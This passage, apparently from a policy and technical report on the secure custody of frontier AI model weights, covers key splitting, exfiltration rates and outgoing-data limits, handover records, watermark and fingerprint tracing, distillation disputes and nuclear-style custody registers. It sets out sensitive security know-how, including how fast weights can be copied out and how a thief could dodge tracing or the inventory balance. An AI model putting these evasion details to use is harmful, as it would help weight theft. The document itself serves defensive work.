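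A's share gives it a veto over opening the package until C has paid and the authorities have approved the sale. Since A already has the weights, C's share only ensures that nobody can open the package at C's data centre before C is ready to take responsibility for it.

Combining the shares recreates the complete key, so A and C should combine them inside the approved enclave. If C then makes an ordinary copy of the weights, A's share no longer gives A any control, which is the intended result in a sale. In a licence like D's, A could keep its share and require both shares each time the machine restarts, but D might then be unable to restart its own defences if A went offline.

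With only two shares, losing one makes the package unreadable. A and C can instead use a method that creates three shares, any two of which open the package, and leave the third with an escrow agent. The agent could then open the package with either company against the other's wishes, so the agent needs written instructions on when to act.

### Thirteen minutes

A's terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second, so copying them takes 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. A 100-gigabit link would take 80 seconds.

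Detecting a theft while it is happening therefore leaves very little time to stop it. If an alarm sounded immediately and an engineer cut the link five minutes later, 375 gigabytes would already have gone. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, and RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of A's weights would leave in 200 seconds.

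Limiting how fast data leaves gives the defenders more time. To make a theft last a full day, A would have to limit the link to about 93 megabits a second. RAND proposes much lower limits. At the third of its five security levels, meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, people who run their own code on the weights could take out less than 1 per cent of the model's size a year. At the fourth level, meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers, hardware would limit the combined output of all continuous outgoing connections to perhaps 5 per cent of the model's size a year. RAND also gives the example of a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour.

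A thief might not need the whole file. Models often work reasonably well with 4 bits per weight, which would halve the size of A's file. To allow for further reductions, RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file.

| Limit on outgoing data | Whole file (1 TB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | A tenth (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, on a 10-gigabit link | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
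| 5 per cent of the file a year | 20 years | 10 years | 2 years |
| 1 per cent of the file a year | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 143 years | 29 years |

The limits must apply to all users combined. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each get a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. Together, those researchers could remove 600 gigabytes in a year. For a model of A's size, that is more than a complete 4-bit copy and far above RAND's own 1 per cent.

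The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. The answer seems to depend on the machine. A limit of 5 per cent of A's file a year allows about 1,600 bytes a second, or roughly 400 tokens of text. That is enough for about ten replies at once, which might suit D's small team or a server that only stores the weights, but it would make B's public service impossible. On the machines that run that service, A has to rely on allowing only text out and on noticing unusual traffic.

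A strict limit would also block the sale, because at 5 per cent of the model a year, the transfer to C would take 20 years. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard requires transfers this large to go on encrypted disks. If A prefers a network, it can make an exception to the limit for one evening, allowing slightly more than 1 terabyte to go to one destination. The connection should close automatically if the transfer exceeds that amount.

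Limits on outgoing data work for model weights only because the files are so large. They don't protect know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that people can pass some of it on in a brief conversation.

### How far practice has come, and what it costs

Signing is the cheapest of these measures and the most widely adopted. The OMS software is free, and signing a model takes one command. NVIDIA signs the models it hosts in its catalogue. According to OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast, the model-sharing site Kaggle has been adding signatures when users upload models and checking them on its own systems. Common programs for loading models, such as PyTorch, do not yet reject files with bad signatures, although Maruseac would like them to. A recipient like C therefore has to remember to run the check.

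*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND guide, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, verifying them with hashes and signatures, and keeping a central inventory of models. These are ordinary measures, but a speaker in the talk *Security* said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their laptops, where limits on a data centre's connections don't protect them.

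Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* (May 2025) reported that two people must authorise access to weights and that the company had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data, which at that stage worked mainly by blocking suspicious traffic. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits until a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed. Its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or those working for a state, according to the policy text quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong.

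Confidential computing has advanced since 2024, when RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it but did not consider it ready for production on AI chips. Nvidia now publishes a design for whole data centres. Support elsewhere is uneven. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, notes that Google's own AI chips did not yet have it. This gap is serious for a developer that runs one model on several companies' chips, because a thief can target the least protected.

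The strictest protections are still plans. RAND's fifth security level is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Thiergart and colleagues' draft of March 2026 aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft leaves open how low the limits on outgoing data should be, and it identifies features that current chips lack. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that the US standards agency NIST write a voluntary standard covering attestation, approval by several people and integrity checks on weights.

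Staff are a large part of the cost. For its third level, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. A company with 2,000 staff would need 100. The draft for the fifth level adds specially built, shielded rooms that nobody may enter alone. Confidential computing also slows some work, partly because sending tasks securely to the AI chip takes longer. A can measure the slowdown by running the same tasks on one machine with the protection on and then off, as Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) did in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

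For the sale to C, the signed lists, fresh key and split shares cost almost nothing beyond staff time, so there is no good reason to skip them. The enclave is worth using if C already has suitable chips. If it does not, A can keep the key until closing and accept that C's administrators will be able to copy the weights afterwards, which C is entitled to allow.

### A sample handover record

This record is for an asset purchase. For a share purchase, it would list the people who control the keys instead of listing the files. All the entries are invented.

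| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | A, sender; C's US subsidiary, recipient |
| Contract | Asset purchase agreement of 14 December 2026; B's hosting contract and D's licence pass to C |
| Model | One set of weights, used for both the general and the restricted version; trained with 3×10^26 operations |
| Files | 204 files, 1.0 terabyte; hash of the signed list: 9f3c…e21a |
| Signature | A's release key, which C received in person on 14 December |
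| Accompanying documents | Seven: bill of materials, provenance statement, safety tests, known weaknesses, incident reports, safety framework, operating instructions |
| Safeguards outside the weights | Classifiers and monitoring software, delivered separately with their own signed list |
| Permissions | Delivery within the US; export classification attached; C will review access by any foreign person, including staff of its parent |
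| Conditions of use | Restricted version for vetted cyber defenders only; internal use unless C approves more |
| Approvals | A's head of security and chief executive; C's head of security |
| Route | Encrypted disks, two couriers, sealed case; left A on 22 February 2027 at 09:10, reached C at 16:45 |
| Check before decryption | All 204 encrypted files match |
| Key release | 26 February at 14:05, both shares, to one enclave; attestation report attached |
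| Check after decryption | All 204 files match; 200 test prompts give the expected results |
| Responsibility passes | 26 February 2027 at 15:40 |
| Other copies | B in Virginia and Ireland, with new keys under C's control from 15:40; D on its premises, with D's own key; A's copy, for deletion by 12 March with evidence to C |
| Continuing duties | A warns C of new weaknesses for two years, or longer if it still has a copy; each reports loss or serious misuse to the other within 24 hours |
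| Signatures | One named officer for each company, with a telephone number staffed at all hours |

The record should state the exact time at which responsibility passes. If that time is 15:40 and someone steals the weights that afternoon, the companies will need to know whether the theft happened before or after the transfer. All times should use the same clock, and each company should keep its own signed copy of the record.

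### Signs that a transfer has gone wrong

If any of these faults appears before both sides sign, C should stop and A remains responsible:

- **A hash does not match.** One damaged file usually means a copying error, and A can send it again. If the replacement also fails, both companies should treat the package as tampered with.
- **The package contains a file that is not on the list.** C should not open it. Model packages can include programs, and an extra one could run as soon as somebody loads the model.
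- **The signature is valid but comes from an unfamiliar key.** Somebody at A may have used the wrong key, or an impostor may have made the package. C should telephone a number it already had.
- **The key broker receives a second request for the key.** A machine may have restarted, or someone may be trying to open another copy elsewhere.
- **The attestation names old software or an unapproved machine.** A should withhold its share even if C offers a plausible explanation and the closing is an hour away.
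- **The files match but the test prompts give the wrong results.** A may have signed the wrong version, or C's serving software may be at fault. Running the same prompts on A's original copy will usually settle which.

Some faults appear only after the handover. The old keys may still open B's copies the next morning, so A's former administrators still have control of them. A's network logs may show that 1.6 terabytes left the network in a week when the only approved transfer went by courier. C's copy would still pass every check, but both companies should assume that someone else has a copy too.

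## Tracing altered and copied models

Changing even one weight changes a file's hash, so the signed lists from the handover can't link an altered model to A, whether a thief altered it or D legitimately fine-tuned or compressed its copy. Researchers have developed several other ways to make that link, which differ in how early A has to prepare and in what an investigator needs from the suspect model.

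| Method | What A does in advance | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | Alters the weights before release | Text that the suspect model wrote |
| Secret-prompt fingerprint | Trains in secret answers before release | A way to ask the suspect model questions |
| Test of shared descent | Nothing | The suspect's weights or, for some tests, only its answers |
| Family tree | Nothing | The suspect's weights and a library of possible ancestors |
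| Proof of training history | Nothing, unless A wants to prove its own history | Records that the suspect's developer made during training |

### Watermarks in the weights

A text watermark is a statistical bias in a model's choice of words. A secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, usually in a way that changes with the context, and the favoured tokens get slightly higher scores. No single word reveals the bias, but over a few hundred tokens the favoured ones appear more often than chance would predict. Hosts usually add the bias in their serving software, so anyone who holds the weights can run the model without it.

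*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) builds the bias into the model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. If U is that layer's table of weights and h is the internal state, the scores are Uh. OpenStamp adds a second table, ΔW, so the scores become (U + ΔW)h, and the added term ΔWh raises the scores of the favoured tokens. To test a text, the developer divides each token's probability under the marked model by its probability under the original, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over the text. A high average suggests that the marked model generated the text.

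The tests used passages of 200 tokens and a threshold at which 1 per cent of ordinary passages set off a false alarm. The detector identified at least 99.9 per cent of the passages from a watermarked Llama-2-7B, and compressing the model to 8 or 4 bits per weight made almost no difference. When another language model paraphrased the text, detection fell to 91 per cent for Llama and 79 per cent for Mistral-7B. After Llama was fine-tuned to follow instructions, the watermark remained detectable in all the news-style text but in only 70 per cent of the answers to instructions.

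Other watermarks have done worse. *MarkTune* (2025) reports 96 per cent detection at the same false-alarm rate, falling to 75 per cent after 8-bit compression and 58 per cent after merging, which combines the weights of two models. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a marked Llama-3.1-8B cut detection from about 98 per cent to 15–25 per cent on text about the subject of the fine-tuning and 28–40 per cent on other text. In the same study, simulating merges while training the watermark into the model raised detection by 25 percentage points on average with one common merging method.

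These studies used different models, texts and amounts of fine-tuning, so A would have to test a watermark on its own model. Watermarking will probably be harder there than on news articles, because the restricted version mostly writes code, where often only one next token is correct and a watermark has little room to favour another.

OpenStamp also works only if the original weights stay secret, because anyone with both the original and marked weights could subtract one from the other and recover ΔW. D already holds an unmarked copy, so A would have to start marking with its next model.

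### Fingerprints that answer to secret prompts

A developer can also train its model to memorise secret pairs of questions and unusual answers, and later ask a suspect model the same questions. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the basic procedure. The test needs only ordinary access to the suspect model, so A could check a commercial service without seeing its weights.

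*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) includes a test of one such method, Chain & Hash, with ten secret questions. A hash function assigns each question one of 256 possible answers, which makes it harder for an owner to invent the correct answers after seeing a suspected copy's replies. Two correct answers out of ten count as a match. An unrelated model choosing from the 256 at random would match about once in 1,500 tests. After compression to 8 or 4 bits, fingerprinted models still gave 60 to 90 per cent of the secret answers, well above the 20 per cent needed for a match.

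Researchers disagree about how well these fingerprints survive. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) argues that memorised answers often disappear after fine-tuning or compression. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two public datasets. Both could be right, since the methods differ and two datasets are a mild test. Merging models also affects some methods more than others. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026), the new method still separated related from unrelated models perfectly when the researchers merged two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, while one rival method did no better than chance.

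Each question used to test a suspect model reveals a secret, because the model's operator can read the question and block it next time. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore put 24,576 fingerprints into a Llama-3.1-8B model without making it less useful. Gloaguen and colleagues instead watermark every answer in a broad domain, such as all text in French. An operator could avoid that test only by blocking the whole domain.

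Fingerprints are most useful for custody when each recipient gets a different set. If a stolen model answered the questions in D's set, A would know the leak began with D's copy. Two licensees who compared their copies might find and remove some of the differences, which is another reason to use many fingerprints. Because the fingerprints make each copy different, each would have its own hashes, and A would need a separate signed list for every recipient.

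### Statistical tests of shared descent

A can test whether a suspect model descends from its own without having prepared anything beforehand, because training leaves traces of a model's starting point. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units whose order is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Fine-tuning alters the units slightly but normally keeps them in the same order. If each unit in a layer of A's model most resembles the unit in the same position in the suspect model, the two models almost certainly began as the same one.

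*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal test. The test pairs each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, measures how much of the original order the pairing preserves, and combines the results from all layers. It produces a p-value, the probability that models trained from separate random starts would match at least this strongly.

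The researchers applied the test to 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly classified them as unrelated.

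A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the units, so the researchers built a second version that compares two parts of each layer that must be shuffled together for the model to keep working. The second version still detected the relationship after they retrained individual layers from scratch, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had gone into a smaller model. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs looked like chance.

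An investigator who cannot access a model's weights can compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the possible parent and each control give the same next token as the suspect. The test reports descent only if the possible parent agrees with the suspect more often than every control does, by a statistically significant margin. Suppose the suspect agrees with A's model, the possible parent, on 1,350 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 900. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the test would report descent.

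Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the true matches, and 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it reported were correct. Using more prompts found more derivatives but also produced more false matches, because the test also picked up models that were similar for other reasons, such as shared training data. The choice of controls had a large effect, and with only four random controls on the more varied set of models, fewer than one in ten reported matches was correct.

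The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test based on models' answers, makes the same assumption. That assumption is reasonable for a careless licensee but not for a thief who expects an investigation.

### Family trees and merged models

Repeating such comparisons across many models can reconstruct their family tree. Such trees are much needed because the model-sharing site Hugging Face had about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and an earlier survey found that more than 60 per cent of its models named no parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, always from the same positions, and compares the sample with a library of known models. Bin Adil and Aamir used it to draw a tree of 55 models.

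In the main test, the tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and flagged none of the 107 unrelated pairs as related. It missed the parent of SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it cannot yet compare models with different numbers of layers.

The same samples can show how much of each parent model went into a merged model. If someone makes each weight of a new model from 60 per cent of X and 40 per cent of Y, those proportions hold at every sampled position, and a standard calculation recovers them. For one model with published proportions of 36, 34 and 30 per cent, the tool estimated 37, 35 and 29. But the investigator has to supply the right candidates. When the true parent was missing from the list, the calculation divided the proportions among more distant ancestors. *SELF* (2025) uses a different mathematical summary of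 the weights and also links merged and pruned models to their sources.

Similarity alone does not show which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third. Establishing that requires release dates and training records.

### Proofs of training history

While the methods above let an outsider investigate a model, a proof of training lets a developer show how it made one. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to particular data and starting weights. Afterwards, without revealing these inputs, it produces a cryptographic proof that the agreed procedure turns them into the finished model. A company accused of copying A could use the proof to show that its own model started from random weights.

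No frontier developer today could prove at reasonable cost how its model was trained. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls the computation prohibitive for models with billions of weights and trillions of pieces of training data. Existing research also concentrates on simple claims, such as whether a dataset was included, while many safety measures are hard to state in a form that can be proved. Developers can instead keep dated checkpoints and let an auditor rerun a few segments of the training. This takes less computation, but it gives less certainty and requires the auditor to see the data.

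### What a match is worth as evidence

Suppose an investigator checks 100,000 models unrelated to A's, using a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. About 1,000 of them will match falsely. If the collection also contains ten real derivatives and the test finds nine, fewer than one in a hundred matches will be genuine. A search of all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face would give about 29,000 false matches.

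The same result is much more conclusive when there is a single suspect. The test is 90 times as likely to match a real derivative as an unrelated model (90 per cent against 1 per cent), so a match multiplies the odds of descent by 90. In the blind search, a match raises the odds from 1 in 10,000 to just below 1 in 100. But if there is already a 50 per cent chance, based on A's network logs and a former employee's messages, that a competitor took the weights, a match raises it to about 99 per cent. This fits the finding by Nikolić and colleagues that nearly all matches were correct when the investigator already suspected a particular parent.

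A second test helps if its errors differ from those of the first. An independent test with the same false-alarm rate would cut the 1,000 false matches to about ten. Two tests that both compare answers might wrongly match the same models because their training data is similar, so it is better to follow a comparison of answers with a comparison of weights.

The advertised false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because no errors in 107 pairs is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8 per cent, or 2,800 false matches in 100,000. OpenStamp's score has no general false-alarm rate, because typical scores depend on who wrote the text. The p-values from Zhu and colleagues are so small that even millions of comparisons would produce practically no false matches by chance. Other errors, such as testing the wrong file, would then matter more. If A had built its model on a public one, an innocent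 company that used the same public model would also match.

A US civil court generally asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. A match from a blind search falls far short of that standard and should only start an investigation. If A wants to use a match in court, it should set the test and threshold in advance, disclose how many models it searched, and let the other side's expert repeat the work. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied copying, and the group's analysis disappeared from its website. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the calculation.

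Even a perfect match proves only descent. A would still have to show who made the copy and that they had no permission.

### When the capability moves and the weights do not

Zhu and colleagues' test counts a distilled model, or student, as independent of its source by definition, and Bin Adil and Aamir say the same about every method based on weights. Secret prompts are also unlikely to carry over to the student, because the distiller would have to ask one of them by chance.

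A watermark in A's text might reveal unauthorised distillation. Training a student model on watermarked text is a standard way to put a watermark into an open model, and an unauthorised student could acquire A's watermark the same way. The distiller could weaken it by paraphrasing the answers or mixing them with other data. A faint trace would also be ambiguous, since people post AI-written text all over the web and a company might have collected some of A's innocently.

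For now, the best evidence usually comes from the developer's own account records. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models and that people linked to DeepSeek had used intermediary services to hide the source of their requests. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Based on network addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies, it attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

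The number of accounts and the coordinated traffic are strong evidence that somebody was harvesting answers. Outsiders had less evidence of who it was, because Anthropic's announcement did not include the underlying records. The figures also don't show how much the answers improved the student models. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek's share would be 300 million tokens and MiniMax's about 26 billion, compared with the trillions used to train a large model from scratch. But developers can use such answers in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good data has a large effect.

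The three laboratories did not immediately respond to reporters' questions. Other critics replied that distillation is common in the industry and that American developers had trained on other people's work without asking. In April the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It promised to share information with US developers and look for ways to hold those responsible accountable. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. The November 2026 US limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies may also slow distillation, because training a student model takes computing power.

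The laboratory that trained the student model has custody of it and should have the duties that come with its capabilities, whether or not the student learned them from A's model. A does not have custody, because it never handed anything over, holds no copy of the student and cannot stop, alter or delete it. If the laboratory's duties depended on where the capabilities came from, a regulator would have to prove distillation before it could require a safety test.

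The idea still works for A's side of the exchange, because A has custody of access to its own model. Besides the usual vetting and rate limits, A can look for coordinated queries and withhold the detailed reasoning that is most useful to a distiller. It can also sue an account holder who breaks a contractual ban on distillation. These measures work best for the restricted version, which has few, known users. On the general version, strict limits would also affect many legitimate customers who send large volumes of similar requests.

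### Licences that later users never see

Some licences are meant to bind every later holder by requiring each one to pass the conditions on. Meta's Llama licences oblige anyone who redistributes the model to include a copy of the agreement. The OpenRAIL licences go further by requiring anyone who shares the model or a derivative to impose the same restrictions on use. They define a derivative to include a model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. These terms cover distillation, but to enforce them the licensor would have to prove that it happened and that the distiller had accepted the licence.

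Licence conditions often disappear as models are passed on. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences across 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of cases where a model passed into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by releasing the result under a more permissive licence. The researchers also built a prototype rule checker that could resolve 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts in applications, so much of the problem looks like carelessness that ordinary software could catch.

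Relabelling a model does not cancel the original terms, and A might still have a claim against the person who removed them. But the next user sees only the permissive licence and has no reason to suspect that the model was ever limited to "vetted defenders only". This is another reason for D's licence to require A's consent before any onward transfer.

### Publishing the weights

Once a model is published, anyone can copy, run and alter it, and nobody can delete every copy. The developer may keep its copyright and licence terms, but it loses practical control of the model. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o proved excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

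The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Some training methods try to remove dangerous knowledge or make it hard to restore. The *International AI Safety Report*'s *Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effects of such methods. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems to have a more lasting effect, but for cyber capabilities it is hard to remove knowledge of attacks without also removing what defenders need.

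Tracing is the only part of custody that publishing a model's weights makes easier in some respects, because many derivatives are also published and anyone can compare the weights. Developers seem to make little use of this. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the reports for the ten most widely downloaded families of open language models released in 2025, though some developers may use such methods without saying so.

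There is still a serious case for openness. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims, support safety research that needs access to a model's internals, and spread power beyond a few companies. Defenders would gain the same privacy and independence that D gets from its own copy, and could adapt the model to their systems. Z.AI publishes open models and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the framework also accepts that release is irreversible and that developers cannot see what happens afterwards.

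Proposals for staged release try to keep some of these benefits while a developer can still change its mind. *Beyond the Binary* would make each increase in openness depend on evidence that the developer can manage the risks. Casper and colleagues describe technical halfway stages:

- **Split models.** The developer keeps some layers on its own servers and gives the customer the rest. This slows the model, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, especially if they are few.
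- **Hardware locks.** The model runs only on approved, secure machines, which smaller users may be unable to afford.
- **Computing on encrypted data.** Users hold an encrypted model but need the developer to prepare each input. Current methods handle models with tens of millions of weights, and A's has about a trillion.

None of these is ready to replace ordinary hosting for a model of A's size. A can still keep the model on its own service first, then license copies to a few customers like D, and only then consider publishing it. It cannot publish just the general version, because both versions use the same weights. Before deciding, A should train the refusals out of a test copy and measure what that copy can do, since some users will make the same change within days of publication. If other open models can already do as much, publishing A's adds little danger. Otherwise, A should wait until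 defenders have used the restricted version to find and repair the flaws that the test copy can exploit.

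## Keeping a register of who holds what

Tests of descent help A only after somebody has found a suspect model. A custody register, which is a running list of every known copy and everyone entitled to use it, can reveal some problems sooner because an inspector can compare it with what is on the disks. Using its handover records, A can build most of the register.

### What to enter

A list of models alone would not tell a regulator that D has a copy of A's. The register needs four kinds of entry:

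| Entry | What identifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, name, training operations | A's model, 3×10^26 operations |
| Version | Hash of the signed file list; the version or versions it came from | The weights that A delivered to D |
| Copy | Serial number, site, storage device, custodian, keyholder | Copy 14, on D's premises |
| Access right | Organisation, permitted users and purposes, end date | D's approved staff, for internal work |

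A hash identifies a version, but all exact copies have the same hash, so each copy needs its own serial number, tied to a particular storage device. A's general and restricted products use the same weights, so the register treats them as one version with different access rights.

Temporary copies need different treatment because B's machines load the weights into memory whenever they run the model, and a busy service may start and stop hundreds of these copies a day. Nuclear accounting offers a useful model in the material balance area, a place where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. B's Irish data centre could be one such area. B would register each stored copy there, state the maximum number of temporary copies it may run at once, and record anything that leaves the building.

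These events need an entry:

- Someone makes, moves or deletes a stored copy.
- Decryption keys or administrator credentials pass to someone else.
- The owner or custodian changes, or someone gains control of either company.
- Someone makes a derivative.
- A grants, changes or withdraws an access right.
- A custodian loses a copy, or discovers that someone could have made one without permission.

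The register should record changes of ownership as well as file movements, because a share purchase can change who controls a capability without moving any files. Each entry should name the person who approved the event and link to the supporting document. To correct a mistake, staff should add a new entry that refers to the old one and leave the old one in place.

### How nuclear material changes hands

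The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the standard terms for these checks. Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency verifies them, partly with its own measurements.

A transfer between two countries under these agreements goes roughly as follows:

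1. The exporting country notifies the agency once the contract exists, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the material for shipping. The notice describes the material, its destination and dates, and the point at which the recipient will take responsibility.
2. The agency may identify the material, measure it and seal it, but may not delay the shipment.
3. The importing country sends its own notice, no later than the day it takes responsibility.
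4. Responsibility passes at the point the two countries have agreed, or on arrival at the latest. A country that the shipment merely crosses does not become responsible.
5. Each country reports the change in its inventory within 30 days of the end of the month, and the agency compares the two reports.

The advance notices apply above a minimum quantity. Small shipments to the same country within three months count together, so an exporter cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a load. A register for AI should likewise count together pieces of a model that are transferred separately.

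National law imposes these duties on companies. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Circumstances requiring advance notification* requires companies under the safeguards agreements to give the commission advance written notice of certain transfers.

Under the nuclear rules, either the sending or the receiving country is responsible for the material at every point in the journey. The same principle would work for AI if responsibility followed each copy, because the sender would remain responsible for the copies it kept.

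The nuclear deadlines are much too slow for model weights. The two-day receipt rule for dangerous pathogens is a better guide, and a signed confirmation within 24 hours would be practical. Requiring notice without giving anyone the power to delay a transfer is also a weaker safeguard for AI, because nobody can recall a copy once the recipient has duplicated it. For the most dangerous models, a regulator would need the power to object during the two weeks.

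Thefts of radioactive material offer some evidence that transfers deserve this attention. Almost 55 per cent of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts that countries reported from 1993 to 2025 happened during transport, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*. But the figure is a poor guide to the risk for model weights, because a thief can copy them from a disk that never moves.

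### The inventory balance

Nuclear accountants compare the amount that should be present with the amount they find. The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula:

unaccounted for = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

Suppose A's register lists 14 stored copies at the start of the quarter: six at A, four at B in Virginia, three at B in Ireland and one at D. Staff make three copies and delete two during the quarter, so there should be 15 at the end, but an inspection finds 14.

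(14 + 3 − 2) − 14 = 1

A plant that handles powders or liquids expects a small difference between its records and its stock, because no measurement is exact. A site that holds countable items should find no difference, and should investigate if it does. Copies of a model are countable, so a missing copy needs an explanation. Someone may have deleted it without recording the deletion, or the register may include a copying job that failed. The disk holding the copy may also be lost or stolen. Serial numbers show which copy is missing, and so whom to ask.

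This method works for plutonium because a thief who takes some leaves less behind. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place:

| What happened | Register | Inspection | Unaccounted for | Copies in existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted a copy and did not enter it | 15 | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Someone stole a disk | 15 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Someone secretly made an extra copy and took it away | 15 | 15 | 0 | 16 |
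| Someone stole a disk and left a secret copy at a registered site | 15 | 15 | 0 | 16 |

Checking serial numbers would expose the last case, because one of the 15 copies found would not be on the list. It would not expose the case above it, in which every registered copy is where it should be. The balance therefore detects lost copies, but it detects theft only if the thief takes the disk as well.

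Nuclear inspectors have a related problem with material that a country never declared. Experience in countries including North Korea showed that checking declared material was not enough, so in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model protocol that gave inspectors more information and wider legal powers. A secret copy of A's model is also undeclared, and making one is far easier than producing plutonium.

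#### Guarding before counting

The IAEA treats accounting as the fundamental safeguard and uses seals, cameras and other barriers to support it. For model weights, barriers should come first and accounting should support them, because limits on outgoing data and approval by two people can prevent secret copying, which counting cannot detect afterwards.

One nuclear reporting rule would also work well for AI weights. A country must report without delay if a barrier has unexpectedly changed in a way that makes unauthorised removal possible, even if nothing is missing. Under such a rule, D would have to tell A if it found that the weights had been readable on an unprotected server all weekend. Even if all 15 copies were still in place, both companies would know to search the network logs.

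Scher and Thiergart also think it more promising to keep a model's weights inside a data centre with strong security, and watch that building closely, than to monitor every running copy. They consider monitoring every copy hard because the monitor would have to know about all the computers that might run one.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a method in which a data centre records what its chips have been doing, and verifiers check whether enough unexplained time remains for a forbidden training run. The method is less likely to detect someone running a secret copy of a model. If B uses 1,000 chips for A in Ireland, they provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If B's logs explain 99 per cent of that time, 7,200 chip-hours remain unexplained. A copy that needs eight chips would use 5,760 chip-hours, so it could run all month without exceeding the unexplained time. B's logs would not show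 a copy that a thief ran on other chips.

### Who should keep the register

The options differ mainly in who can see the entries and how easily someone can leave one out.

| | Secrecy | Cost | What a thief could learn from it | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | Outsiders see nothing | Mostly staff time | Where one company's copies are | Each sets up its own |
| National register | Officials see every company's entries | Staff, inspectors and a secure system | Where every registered copy in the country is | Must file reports unless exempt |
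| Register shared between countries | Foreign officials see some entries | Highest, because people must resolve mismatches | Copies in several countries | Can usually report to their own regulator |
| Tamper-evident log | Depends on who may read it | Software and care of the signing keys | The same as the register it protects | Can use free software |

#### Each company keeps its own

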